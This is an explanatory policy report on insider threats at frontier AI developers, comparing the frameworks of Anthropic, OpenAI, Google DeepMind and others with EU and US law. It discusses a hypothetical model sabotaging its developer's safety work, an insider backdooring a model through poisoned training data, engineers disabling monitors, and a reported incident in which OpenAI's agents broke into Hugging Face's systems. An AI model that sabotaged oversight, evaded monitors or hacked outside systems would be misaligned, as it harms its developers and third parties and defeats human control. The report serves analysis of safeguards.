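Anthropic's argument about AI research concerns a model that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic fears that such a model, working inside the company with little supervision, might pursue its own goals and quietly damage the company's systems or safety work. Stopping employees from stealing the weights would not reduce this risk.

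However, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard at this threshold, and the standard's stated aim is to stop attackers from stealing weights. The requirement would make little sense if theft were irrelevant. Anthropic could answer that the standard has other uses, such as keeping compromised components out of its development systems. It also wrote only that the scenarios "generally" do not depend on theft. For the next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, it required at least enough security to protect against theft by states. Theft evidently mattered more to Anthropic as models became better at research, but an entry-level researcher that a thief can copy thousands of times may already be worth stealing.

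Human insiders also matter in the sabotage scenario. An engineer with access to the weights could disable the monitoring meant to catch a misbehaving model, or tamper with its training so that it misbehaves. The argument is a fair reason to spend less on preventing theft at this threshold, but a weak reason to exclude people with high-level access from the whole standard.

### Who counts as an insider at a cloud provider

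Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which has led to a dispute over whether the company meets its own standard. In a public online discussion, a critic argued that it probably does not. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exception for teams at the companies that host its models. A senior executive at one of these companies could order such a team to take the weights and give it nearly unlimited physical access to the machines, and a competent team would then probably succeed.

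The critic estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But he argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand a class of attackers, whether or not they were motivated to attack.

A security executive at Anthropic replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models and makes no exception for cloud providers. Another employee said the May 2025 exclusion put the critic's scenario out of scope. He read "insider" broadly, in line with the CISA definition, so it could include a partner's staff. The critic and several others in the discussion had taken the word to mean people who work for Anthropic.

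The policy's wording gives the critic some support. Anthropic attached its footnote to the words "internal employees" and covered partners' environments in a separate requirement. A technician at Amazon is not an internal employee of Anthropic in any ordinary sense. But a technician authorized to maintain the servers poses much the same problem as an employee with similar access, and it would be odd to call only one of them an insider.

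Later in the discussion, the second Anthropic employee said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and he did not know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. Under his reading, the exclusion covers fewer people outside Anthropic, but his answer to the critic is also weaker. A cloud provider executive who can get into the building but isn't authorized to access the weights would no longer be a sophisticated insider, so the executive's espionage team would be back in scope. The employee said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version.

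Whether Anthropic falls short then depends on how well the cloud providers' technical controls work. One participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff, however senior, can reach customers' data. NCC Group, an outside security firm, had reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to resist such attacks. Nobody in the discussion cited a test of the machines that hold Anthropic's weights, so the critic's conclusion remains unproven.

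### How many employees are "few"

In the same dispute, estimates of the excluded group's size varied widely with the definition. The critic estimated that the broad reading covers 2,000 to 3,000 people, while those he had asked about the policy expected 50 to 100. The second Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought most people who fit the definition worked for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote of a "relatively small number of employees" in its policy but did not say how many, or at what number it would reconsider.

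The chance of having a malicious insider grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 people in a group stay loyal that year is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance that at least one turns is about 9.5%. For 1,000 people, the chance that at least one turns is about 63%.

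| People with access | At least one turns within a year | At least two turn within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The first three rows use the numbers from RAND's SL3 limits. If the true chance per person were ten times lower, 1,000 people would pose about the same risk as 100 do in the table. Nobody knows the real figure, and it presumably varies a good deal with how carefully a company vets its staff. But for any fixed chance per person, a growing company becomes more likely to employ at least one malicious insider. The risk also accumulates over time. If 100 people each have the same 0.1% chance each year, the chance that at least one turns malicious within five years is about 39%.

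Monitoring or limits on output may stop a malicious insider from stealing a model. So Anthropic could keep the risk low as it grows if it held the number of people with access roughly constant, or gave most of them tools that make copying very difficult. As it hires, the company would therefore need to recheck the claim that few employees could steal a model.

Knowledge is harder to restrict than files. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with methods for improving models, which exist partly in people's heads. Some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rule that only 20 people may copy the weights does not stop a researcher outside that group from explaining to a rival how to train a similar model.

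### Recruitment and the two-person rule

If multi-party authorization means that a theft needs two malicious people, the yearly risk for a group of 100 falls from 9.5% to about 0.5%, as the last column of the table shows. Even 0.5% is an overestimate if insiders turn independently, since the two would also have to find each other and hold the right permissions. The benefit shrinks as the group grows. With 1,000 people, the chance that at least two turn in a given year is about 26%.

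These figures hold only if people turn independently. They don't when an outside party recruits them, because the same recruiter can approach one employee after another until two agree, then tell them when to file and approve the request. The two events then have a common cause, so multiplying their small probabilities understates the risk.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 4% chance each year that a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group tries to recruit staff at the company, and that half of these attempts win over the two people needed. That alone adds a risk of 2% a year, four times the risk from 100 independent employees. Reducing the group from 100 people to 20 would help less than the table suggests, because the recruiter would have fewer people to choose from but would still need only two.

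Recruitment may also be easier than it sounds. RAND noted that recruiters need not reveal who they are or what they want, and can adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. A recruiter might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that leaking a file will slow it down, and tell a colleague who wants more openness that the public has a right to know. Neither employee would need to know that the other was involved, or that both were working for the same government. RAND also described a slower method in which a state trains people before they apply for sensitive jobs. Two employees placed this way would already be working together when the company gave them access.

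A company can make such pairs less useful by having its system choose the second approver at random. In a group of 100 with two recruits, a request from one of them would reach the other about 1% of the time. Otherwise it would go to a colleague who might refuse or report it. The recruits could keep trying, so the company would also have to notice when someone makes repeated requests without a good reason.

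## How other developers' frameworks treat insiders

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have security rules that protect model weights from insiders. But their main rules on misuse apply to models that outsiders can use, so they largely don't cover an evaluator who asks an internal model for help with a pathogen.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of which dates from 15 April 2025, describes the severe risks the company tracks and the safeguards they call for. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. On releasing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind has one framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and version 3.1 dates from 17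 April 2026.

OpenAI's two documents set very different thresholds for serious harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the governance framework, a risk can count as serious if a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If an employee used a hacking model to cause $5 billion in damage, only the governance framework would cover it.

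### Misuse by employees

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat, which is close to Anthropic's threshold for such weapons. OpenAI then requires safeguards against misuse "before external deployment". Vera uses the model before anyone outside the company does, so this rule would not restrict what she asks it. A separate part of the framework covers increasing safeguards before internal use, so OpenAI can go further than its table of thresholds requires.

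The table contains one safeguard for internal use, but it addresses a different threat. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Some of the same controls might hinder Vera, for example if she told an AI agent to break into a colleague's account and a monitor stopped it. But a model that answers her questions about pathogens is doing what its user wants, so there is no disobedience for the safeguard to detect.

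An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the new attention to misalignment inside the company but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance is required, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection applies to human insiders too, because a company can truthfully report that it monitors its staff whether it catches nearly all misuse or hardly any.

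Google DeepMind's framework excludes internal misuse more explicitly. Once a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels for misuse, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level with measures such as safety training and monitoring, but "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". If Vera worked there, her helpful-only model could reach the level for biological weapons and the framework would still not require any check on her conversations.

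Google justifies the exclusion by saying that different capabilities cause severe harm in different kinds of deployment. That is plausible for misuse that depends on large numbers of users, because far more people use a public product than an unreleased model. Google can also interview its employees and dismiss them, which it can't do with the public. But the explanation doesn't fit an evaluator who already intends harm and has a model that never refuses. Google notes that other security considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures than the framework specifies, so it may still monitor such employees.

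Google DeepMind has different rules for models that are good at AI research. It requires deployment safeguards for "external deployment and high-risk internal deployment" of these models, and it lists misuse among the ways that research ability could lead to severe harm. The rules might therefore cover an engineer who used such a model to sabotage the company's other models. But Google judges the remaining risk partly by the model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do unprompted. At a lower threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, Google may accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A model's propensities are weak evidence about the risk from insiders, because a model with no tendency toward sabotage may still carry it out when an engineer asks.

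OpenAI's governance framework also covers less inside the company than outside it. Its risk assessments apply to models deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. OpenAI does not specify whether it means circumvention by a model or by a person. The wording might cover an engineer who used a model to disable monitoring, but an employee whose job entitles her to ask a model for help with a pathogen can get that help without circumventing anything.

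### Theft and tampering

The security part of OpenAI's governance framework has an entry headed "Insider threats", which says that "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened and subject to regular training." OpenAI also monitors internal activity for anomalies, runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and restricts outgoing data by default. The entry makes no exception for employees with high-level access or for people who work for a state, whereas Anthropic excluded both groups from its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025. But OpenAI only describes its measures and does not promise to stop any particular kind of insider. Anthropic made its exclusion because it had named the attackers its standard should stop.

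These measures would work better against some insiders than others. Training mainly helps with careless staff. Screening could reveal a false identity or a criminal record, but OpenAI does not say what it checks or whether it repeats the check after hiring. *AI Security Priorities* considered ordinary commercial background checks inadequate against foreign recruitment. Anomaly monitoring could catch an accountant who suddenly opens a folder of model files, but would be less likely to catch Vera, whose normal work resembles the misuse it should detect.

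Restrictions on outgoing data are more useful against theft because they do not depend on recognizing a disloyal person. OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logs. Staff need authorization to work with a model's parameters through an interface, and OpenAI limits the rate at which they can do so. The protection depends on that rate, which OpenAI does not publish. RAND's example quota of one gigabyte a month would delay a lone thief for years. At a hypothetical one gigabyte a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take less than three years, or 100 days if the copy were compressed to a tenth of the size.

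OpenAI gives multi-party approval as an example of its access controls but does not explain who chooses the second approver, which matters if two employees are colluding.

Google DeepMind has recommended security levels that depend on a model's capabilities. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest change as a higher bar for misuse risks, called Security Level 2+, which adds measures against insider threats and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND makes defending against insiders a main goal only at SL3, so Google has adopted part of that higher level. If the added measures cover every insider, Google's standard is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard in this respect. But "measures against" a threat can mean anything from a training course to RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy the weights.

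Google can also meet its security condition without reaching the recommended level. For example, it can judge its security adequate if existing protections match or exceed those that others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. If every leading developer were weak against insiders, Google could accept the same weakness. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, in which case they would no longer need protection from theft. Google considers competitors' safeguards for a reason similar to the one Anthropic gives in version 3.0 of the RSP, which is that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company applies them.

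Both companies cover tampering, but in different places. Google's security measures aim to prevent the "exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights". This would cover an engineer who replaced a finished model file with an altered one. Vera's backdoor is a harder case because it would enter the weights through an authorized training run on her poisoned examples, although nobody had authorized the backdoor itself.

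OpenAI's security program protects both training data and weights and aims to preserve their integrity, so it covers Vera's backdoor more naturally. However, the specific measures OpenAI lists mostly concern who can reach the weights and where data can go. They do not include having a second person review changes to code or data. OpenAI describes the list as non-exhaustive, and companies often keep security details private, so the omission is not evidence that OpenAI lacks such reviews.

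### When the safeguards begin

OpenAI's rules on theft apply earlier than its rules on misuse. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High in any of the three areas needs security controls while it is still in development. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI lists at that level. In 2024, Anthropic similarly required the ASL-3 Security Standard, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Both companies seem to have thought that theft was the main threat that people posed to such models.

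At the Critical capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A halt does not protect existing weights from theft, because they remain on the company's servers and an employee can copy them just as easily while training is paused.

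The measures under "Insider threats" are part of the general security program in OpenAI's governance framework and are not tied to any capability threshold. Screening and anomaly monitoring should therefore already apply to someone like Vera before her models become dangerous. This is an advantage over a rule that begins only at a threshold, because a company needs to know whom it has hired before it gives them a dangerous model. However, the framework does not commit OpenAI to stricter vetting once a model reaches a higher tier.

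Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but employees may already have used the model for some time by then, as Anthropic's staff did for six weeks with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Google reduces this gap by running its risk process at various points in development and by setting alert thresholds, which a model should cross before it reaches a critical level. When a model crosses one, the company draws up a response plan. The plan may simply be to raise the threshold if Google concludes that the danger is still distant and the risk acceptable.

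### OpenAI's changes after the July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began strengthening its internal controls. On 7 August, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's new measures included stronger encryption of weights, restricted network access and additional monitoring. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

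On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that a new version was in preparation. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new version. The April 2025 version therefore appears to have remained in force, although OpenAI's practice had moved well beyond it.

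OpenAI made the August changes mainly to contain AI systems, but some of the changes also limit human insiders. OpenAI was reducing standing privileges, the permanent access that Anthropic's 2024 plan also ruled out for weights. Someone who takes over an engineer's laptop would then have access to much less. The company also separated its riskier work from the internet, so that breaking into one system would not by itself provide a connection to the outside. A person trying to send weights to an outside server would face the same barrier as a model. OpenAI was also improving its collection of security logs, which would help to establish afterwards who had done what.

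The new monitoring system covers part of what an employee might do with a model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most urgent alerts, the system notifies the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Involving three teams makes it harder for one disloyal researcher to dismiss an alert about his own project.

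Suppose Vera tells an Astra agent to search the company's servers for weight files and copy them to her machine. The agent needs tools to do this, and since 7 August OpenAI has required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The investigators should therefore see the attempted theft, whether the idea came from Vera or from the model. If she instead asks Astra how to grow a pathogen and reads the answer on her screen, Astra needs no tools, so the requirement does not apply. OpenAI may monitor such conversations by other means. Extending the new system to them would take more computing power, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring already used about 20% as much as the monitored models.

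OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Its headings suggest that OpenAI still divides the problem as it did in 2025. The heading for internal deployment includes "test alignment, closely monitor behavior", while the heading for external deployment includes protection against misuse.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that employees in the internal stage can connect models to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, and its code and internal infrastructure. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring, and watches in particular for models that evade security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorized destinations. These connections are useful for ordinary work, but they also increase what an intruder could reach through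 a hijacked account, because the intruder could ask the model to search years of messages and code.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers

The other large developers also organize their frameworks around what a model can do. Meta published its current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The framework concentrates on catastrophic risks in chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Version 1.1 of Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* covered catastrophes that could result directly from "the development or release" of a model. "Development" includes harm that happens before the public gets access. If an evaluator used an unreleased model to plan a pathogen release, that release would be a catastrophe arising during development, even though the definition does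 not mention employees.

xAI updated its framework on 30 June 2026. In the previous version, of 31 December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) named two main categories of risk, "malicious use and loss of control", and applied to the development of models as well as their release. Malicious use is a broad enough term to include an employee's. In the newer version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) bases its safety tests on three kinds of model behavior. One is abuse potential, such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. The others are concerning propensities, such as deceiving the user, and capabilities that can serve both good and harmful purposes, such as hacking.

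Tests of jailbreak resistance measure how well a model's safeguards withstand attacks. An employee with a reduced-safeguard model doesn't need to jailbreak it, so xAI can learn little from a good result about the risk she poses. The tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant to insiders because they show how much an employee could gain from the model once its safeguards are gone.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's document, tracks capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the test is whether a model could significantly help "an actor" to develop and deploy one. That actor could be a Microsoft employee. But a broad definition of the danger protects against insiders only if the resulting safeguards, unlike a filter on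 the public product, also work inside the company.

Amazon also has a policy, the Frontier Model Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes it in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google face a second insider risk because they host Anthropic's models, so some of their staff can reach machines that run another developer's weights. If a host's framework covered only its own models, protection against that risk would depend on its contracts with Anthropic and on technical controls such as Amazon's Nitro System.

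METR counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind, including smaller companies such as Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. None of the twelve is Chinese, though a Chinese developer may have published a framework since then. METR compiled the list when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was current, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all since replaced the versions it compared. A company without a published framework can still have strong rules for its staff.

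### Shared guidance

METR (2025) published an example framework that developers can draw on when they write rules for insiders. In it, a hypothetical company would protect unreleased weights by encrypting them, limiting "unmonitored internal access" and adopting measures against insider threats. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework has much the same elements, with separate entries for weights, interface access and insiders. The two are probably similar because OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy legal requirements that other developers must also meet.

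METR's example exempts models that are less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from a model weaker than one available for free, but it makes less sense for tampering. If an insider planted a backdoor in an exempt model that a hospital used to sort patients' messages, the existence of a better free model would not protect the hospital.

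Developers can also set common standards through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI considers the Forum's feedback when assessing risks, and Google DeepMind cites the Forum's technical reports as part of the wider discussion behind its own framework. Joint standards could be especially useful for vetting and access limits, because a company that imposes strict rules alone may lose researchers to competitors with looser ones.

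### The three leading developers compared

The table compares the rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to or described. The companies may do more than they have published.

| Framework | How it refers to insiders | Harms covered | Application to internal use | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Plans to search development records for worrying behavior by insiders; recommends that the industry guard against employees with "maximal levels of access" | Misuse for chemical or biological weapons, theft, sabotage and manipulated training | Yes for automated research; less clear for an evaluator who misuses a model for weapons | Ability to help with such weapons; automated research |
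| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | The table of thresholds does not distinguish employees from other users | Misuse; theft through security controls | Security controls during development; misuse safeguards at High before external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity | High or Critical capability |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "Insider threats", covering employees and contractors | Mainly theft; also compromise of weights and training data | Security measures cover unreleased weights; risk assessments cover some internal use | None stated for the insider measures |
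| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Measures against insider threats at Security Level 2+, according to the commentary on version 3.1 | Misuse, theft, unauthorized modification of weights | Security yes; misuse safeguards no; research-related safeguards for "high-risk" internal use | Critical or Tracked Capability Levels |

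## What the law requires

Developers wrote their safety frameworks as voluntary policies, but the EU and three US states have since made parts of them compulsory. Large developers now have to explain how they protect model weights from their own staff as well as from outsiders. Each company can decide how strong that protection should be, and the rules cover theft more thoroughly than misuse by an employee.

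### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but it does not mention insiders. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, though doing so is not conclusive proof.

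A company that signs the chapter must define a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The chapter defines insider threats to include hostile operations by anyone with access to sensitive resources, such as senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company.

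Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard is hard to reconcile with this definition, because since May 2025 it has excluded everyone who can access the weights from the threats it covers. Anthropic, which signed the Code, could answer that it does defend against some insiders and that the Code sets no minimum. The benchmark for outside attackers is a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code has no equivalent figures for insiders, such as how many employees might collude or how much access they start with.

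The Code is more specific about defences. Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control this access. They must also limit how many people have direct access, though the Code does not give a number, and recheck authorizations at least every six months. They must keep a register of every device that holds the weights and set up an alert for when someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage. A signatory that departs from a listed measure must achieve the same objective another way and justify the change.

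Signatories also have to carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing", which RAND recommended only from SL4. The Code does not explain what this testing involves. A company might, for example, have someone pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for a file, then see whether she reports it. The Code's list does not include multi-party authorization, which RAND recommended from SL3, so a company could meet the Code's specific requirements while letting one engineer copy the weights without a colleague's approval.

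The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to check training data for signs of tampering. This check could expose the backdoor that Vera, the hypothetical evaluator, hides in a training set, if her examples look unusual enough. The requirement does not mention the practice environments and automated graders that also shape a model.

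The Code is less clear about what signatories must do about Vera's misuse of a helpful-only model. It counts a developer's own use of a model as "use", and its references to a model's risks include the risks of versions with few or no safeguards. Signatories may continue to use a model only if those risks are acceptable, and they must assess the risk that the model helps malicious people build biological weapons. Together, these provisions seem to cover Vera's conversations.

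But the Code also requires companies to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to take "appropriate security measures for the evaluations". The security measures it lists protect the weights and the systems around them, and none involves reading evaluators' prompts. The Code lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs elsewhere, as one example of a safety measure. A signatory therefore has good reason to monitor Vera's prompts but no explicit duty to do so.

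### Who has signed and who enforces the rules

The European Commission's list of signatories to the code of practice includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, but it must still show another way that it complies with the AI Act. Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

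The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on new general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For older models, enforcement begins a year later, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

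Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model that describes the Security Goal, the measures taken to meet it, and how closely those measures match guidance such as RAND's report on securing model weights. They can redact this report only on the basis of national security law. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies can remove details that would weaken their security if published. Regulators can therefore find out which insiders a signatory defends against, but outsiders may not be able to. This secrecy has a sound purpose, because a thief could use a list of gaps in the insider program.

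Signatories must also report the theft of model weights within five days of learning of it. The Code defines this as access or transfer by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". An engineer who is allowed to work with the weights and sells a copy does not fit that phrase perfectly. But the Code directs companies to interpret its terms in light of its purpose, so a company that did not report such a sale would have a weak defence.

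### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

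This wording covers theft and some tampering, because an engineer who copies the weights transfers them and one who overwrites a model file modifies them. It is less clear whether the wording covers a backdoor, and the same is true of Google DeepMind's framework.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. One developer could promise that no single employee can copy the weights, another could report only that it trains its staff every year, and both would have described their approach. A developer could probably even disclose that it does not defend against its most trusted engineers. The law mainly makes such choices public and holds developers to what they have written.

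SB 53 also requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is close to the one in OpenAI's governance framework, and a pathogen released with help from an internal model could easily exceed it. SB 53 therefore seems to require some account of misuse by staff, which Google DeepMind's framework leaves out of its misuse safeguards. But the law's only example is a model circumventing oversight, and a developer may be tempted to write only about that. OpenAI's governance framework closely follows the example.

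California's rules for reporting theft are weaker than the EU's. Under SB 53, developers must report unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, only if it causes death or injury. If an employee sold a model to a competitor and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the framework must describe how the developer secures weights against "internal or external parties" and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could probably use much the same text on insiders in both states. But the states set different deadlines for reporting incidents, which Pozza, Scott and White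 give as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

Illinois went further with SB 315, enacted in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audits are annual, and developers must publish the results. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

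SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to publish a framework under it until 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, and the developer must review its risk assessments both before releasing a model and before its "extensive internal use".

An auditor could check a developer's promises about insiders against its records. If the framework said that everyone with access to the weights had passed a background check, the auditor could ask for a list of those people and the record of each check. The auditor would have little to test if the framework said only that the company takes insider threats seriously. Audits may therefore give cautious companies a reason to make fewer specific promises.

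The federal government may challenge all three laws. In December 2025, an executive order set up a process for identifying state AI policies to contest. The next month, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It has no penalties of its own, though a regulator might conceivably treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

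The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the internal controls "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models and prevent the models from hacking. The description of the four layers does not mention employees, vetting or theft of weights.

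The accord could still help against insiders indirectly. An outside auditor who checks whether monitoring works might notice that one engineer can switch it off. The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards, which could include rules on access.

| Text | Legal force | Protection against insiders | Internal use | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is enforceable for new models since August 2026 | Security Goal must cover insider threats; background checks, integrity tests, checks of training data | Included in risk assessment, even for versions without safeguards | Outside security reviews as appropriate; outside evaluation of most new models |
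| California, SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Framework must describe protection of weights from "internal or external parties" | Framework must cover catastrophic risk; regular summaries to the state | No required audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Same as California | Framework must cover catastrophic risk | No required audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In effect from January 2027; framework required from January 2028 | Framework must describe protection of unreleased weights | Review before extensive internal use | Annual audit with published results |
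| White House accord | Voluntary | None stated | Monitoring of models during training and deployment | Outside auditor or evaluator |

### Legal limits on vetting and monitoring staff

Employment and privacy law restrict what a company may do to find a disloyal employee. Banks have faced this problem for longer than AI developers have. SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024), written for the US financial industry, attributes its latest update partly to restrictions on employee surveillance and profiling and to legal barriers to background checks.

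In the EU, Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an employer to process data on criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorizes it. A developer with offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich may therefore need a different procedure in each, and may sometimes be unable to check an engineer's criminal record. The Code of Practice requires background checks but does not define them. If the law rules out a criminal record check, the company could verify the engineer's identity, qualifications and previous jobs, and give her less access to the weights.

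US federal law mostly regulates how an employer carries out a background check. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a report from an outside firm must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy. These rules help applicants correct mistakes in the report and do little to hinder vetting, but they make it harder to recheck existing staff in secret, although the Act has an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct.

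Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. Anthropic's plan to use AI to search its development records for worrying behavior by insiders could conflict with this rule if the plan covered staff in Europe. The system could flag an engineer, but a person would normally have to consider the case before the company dismissed her.

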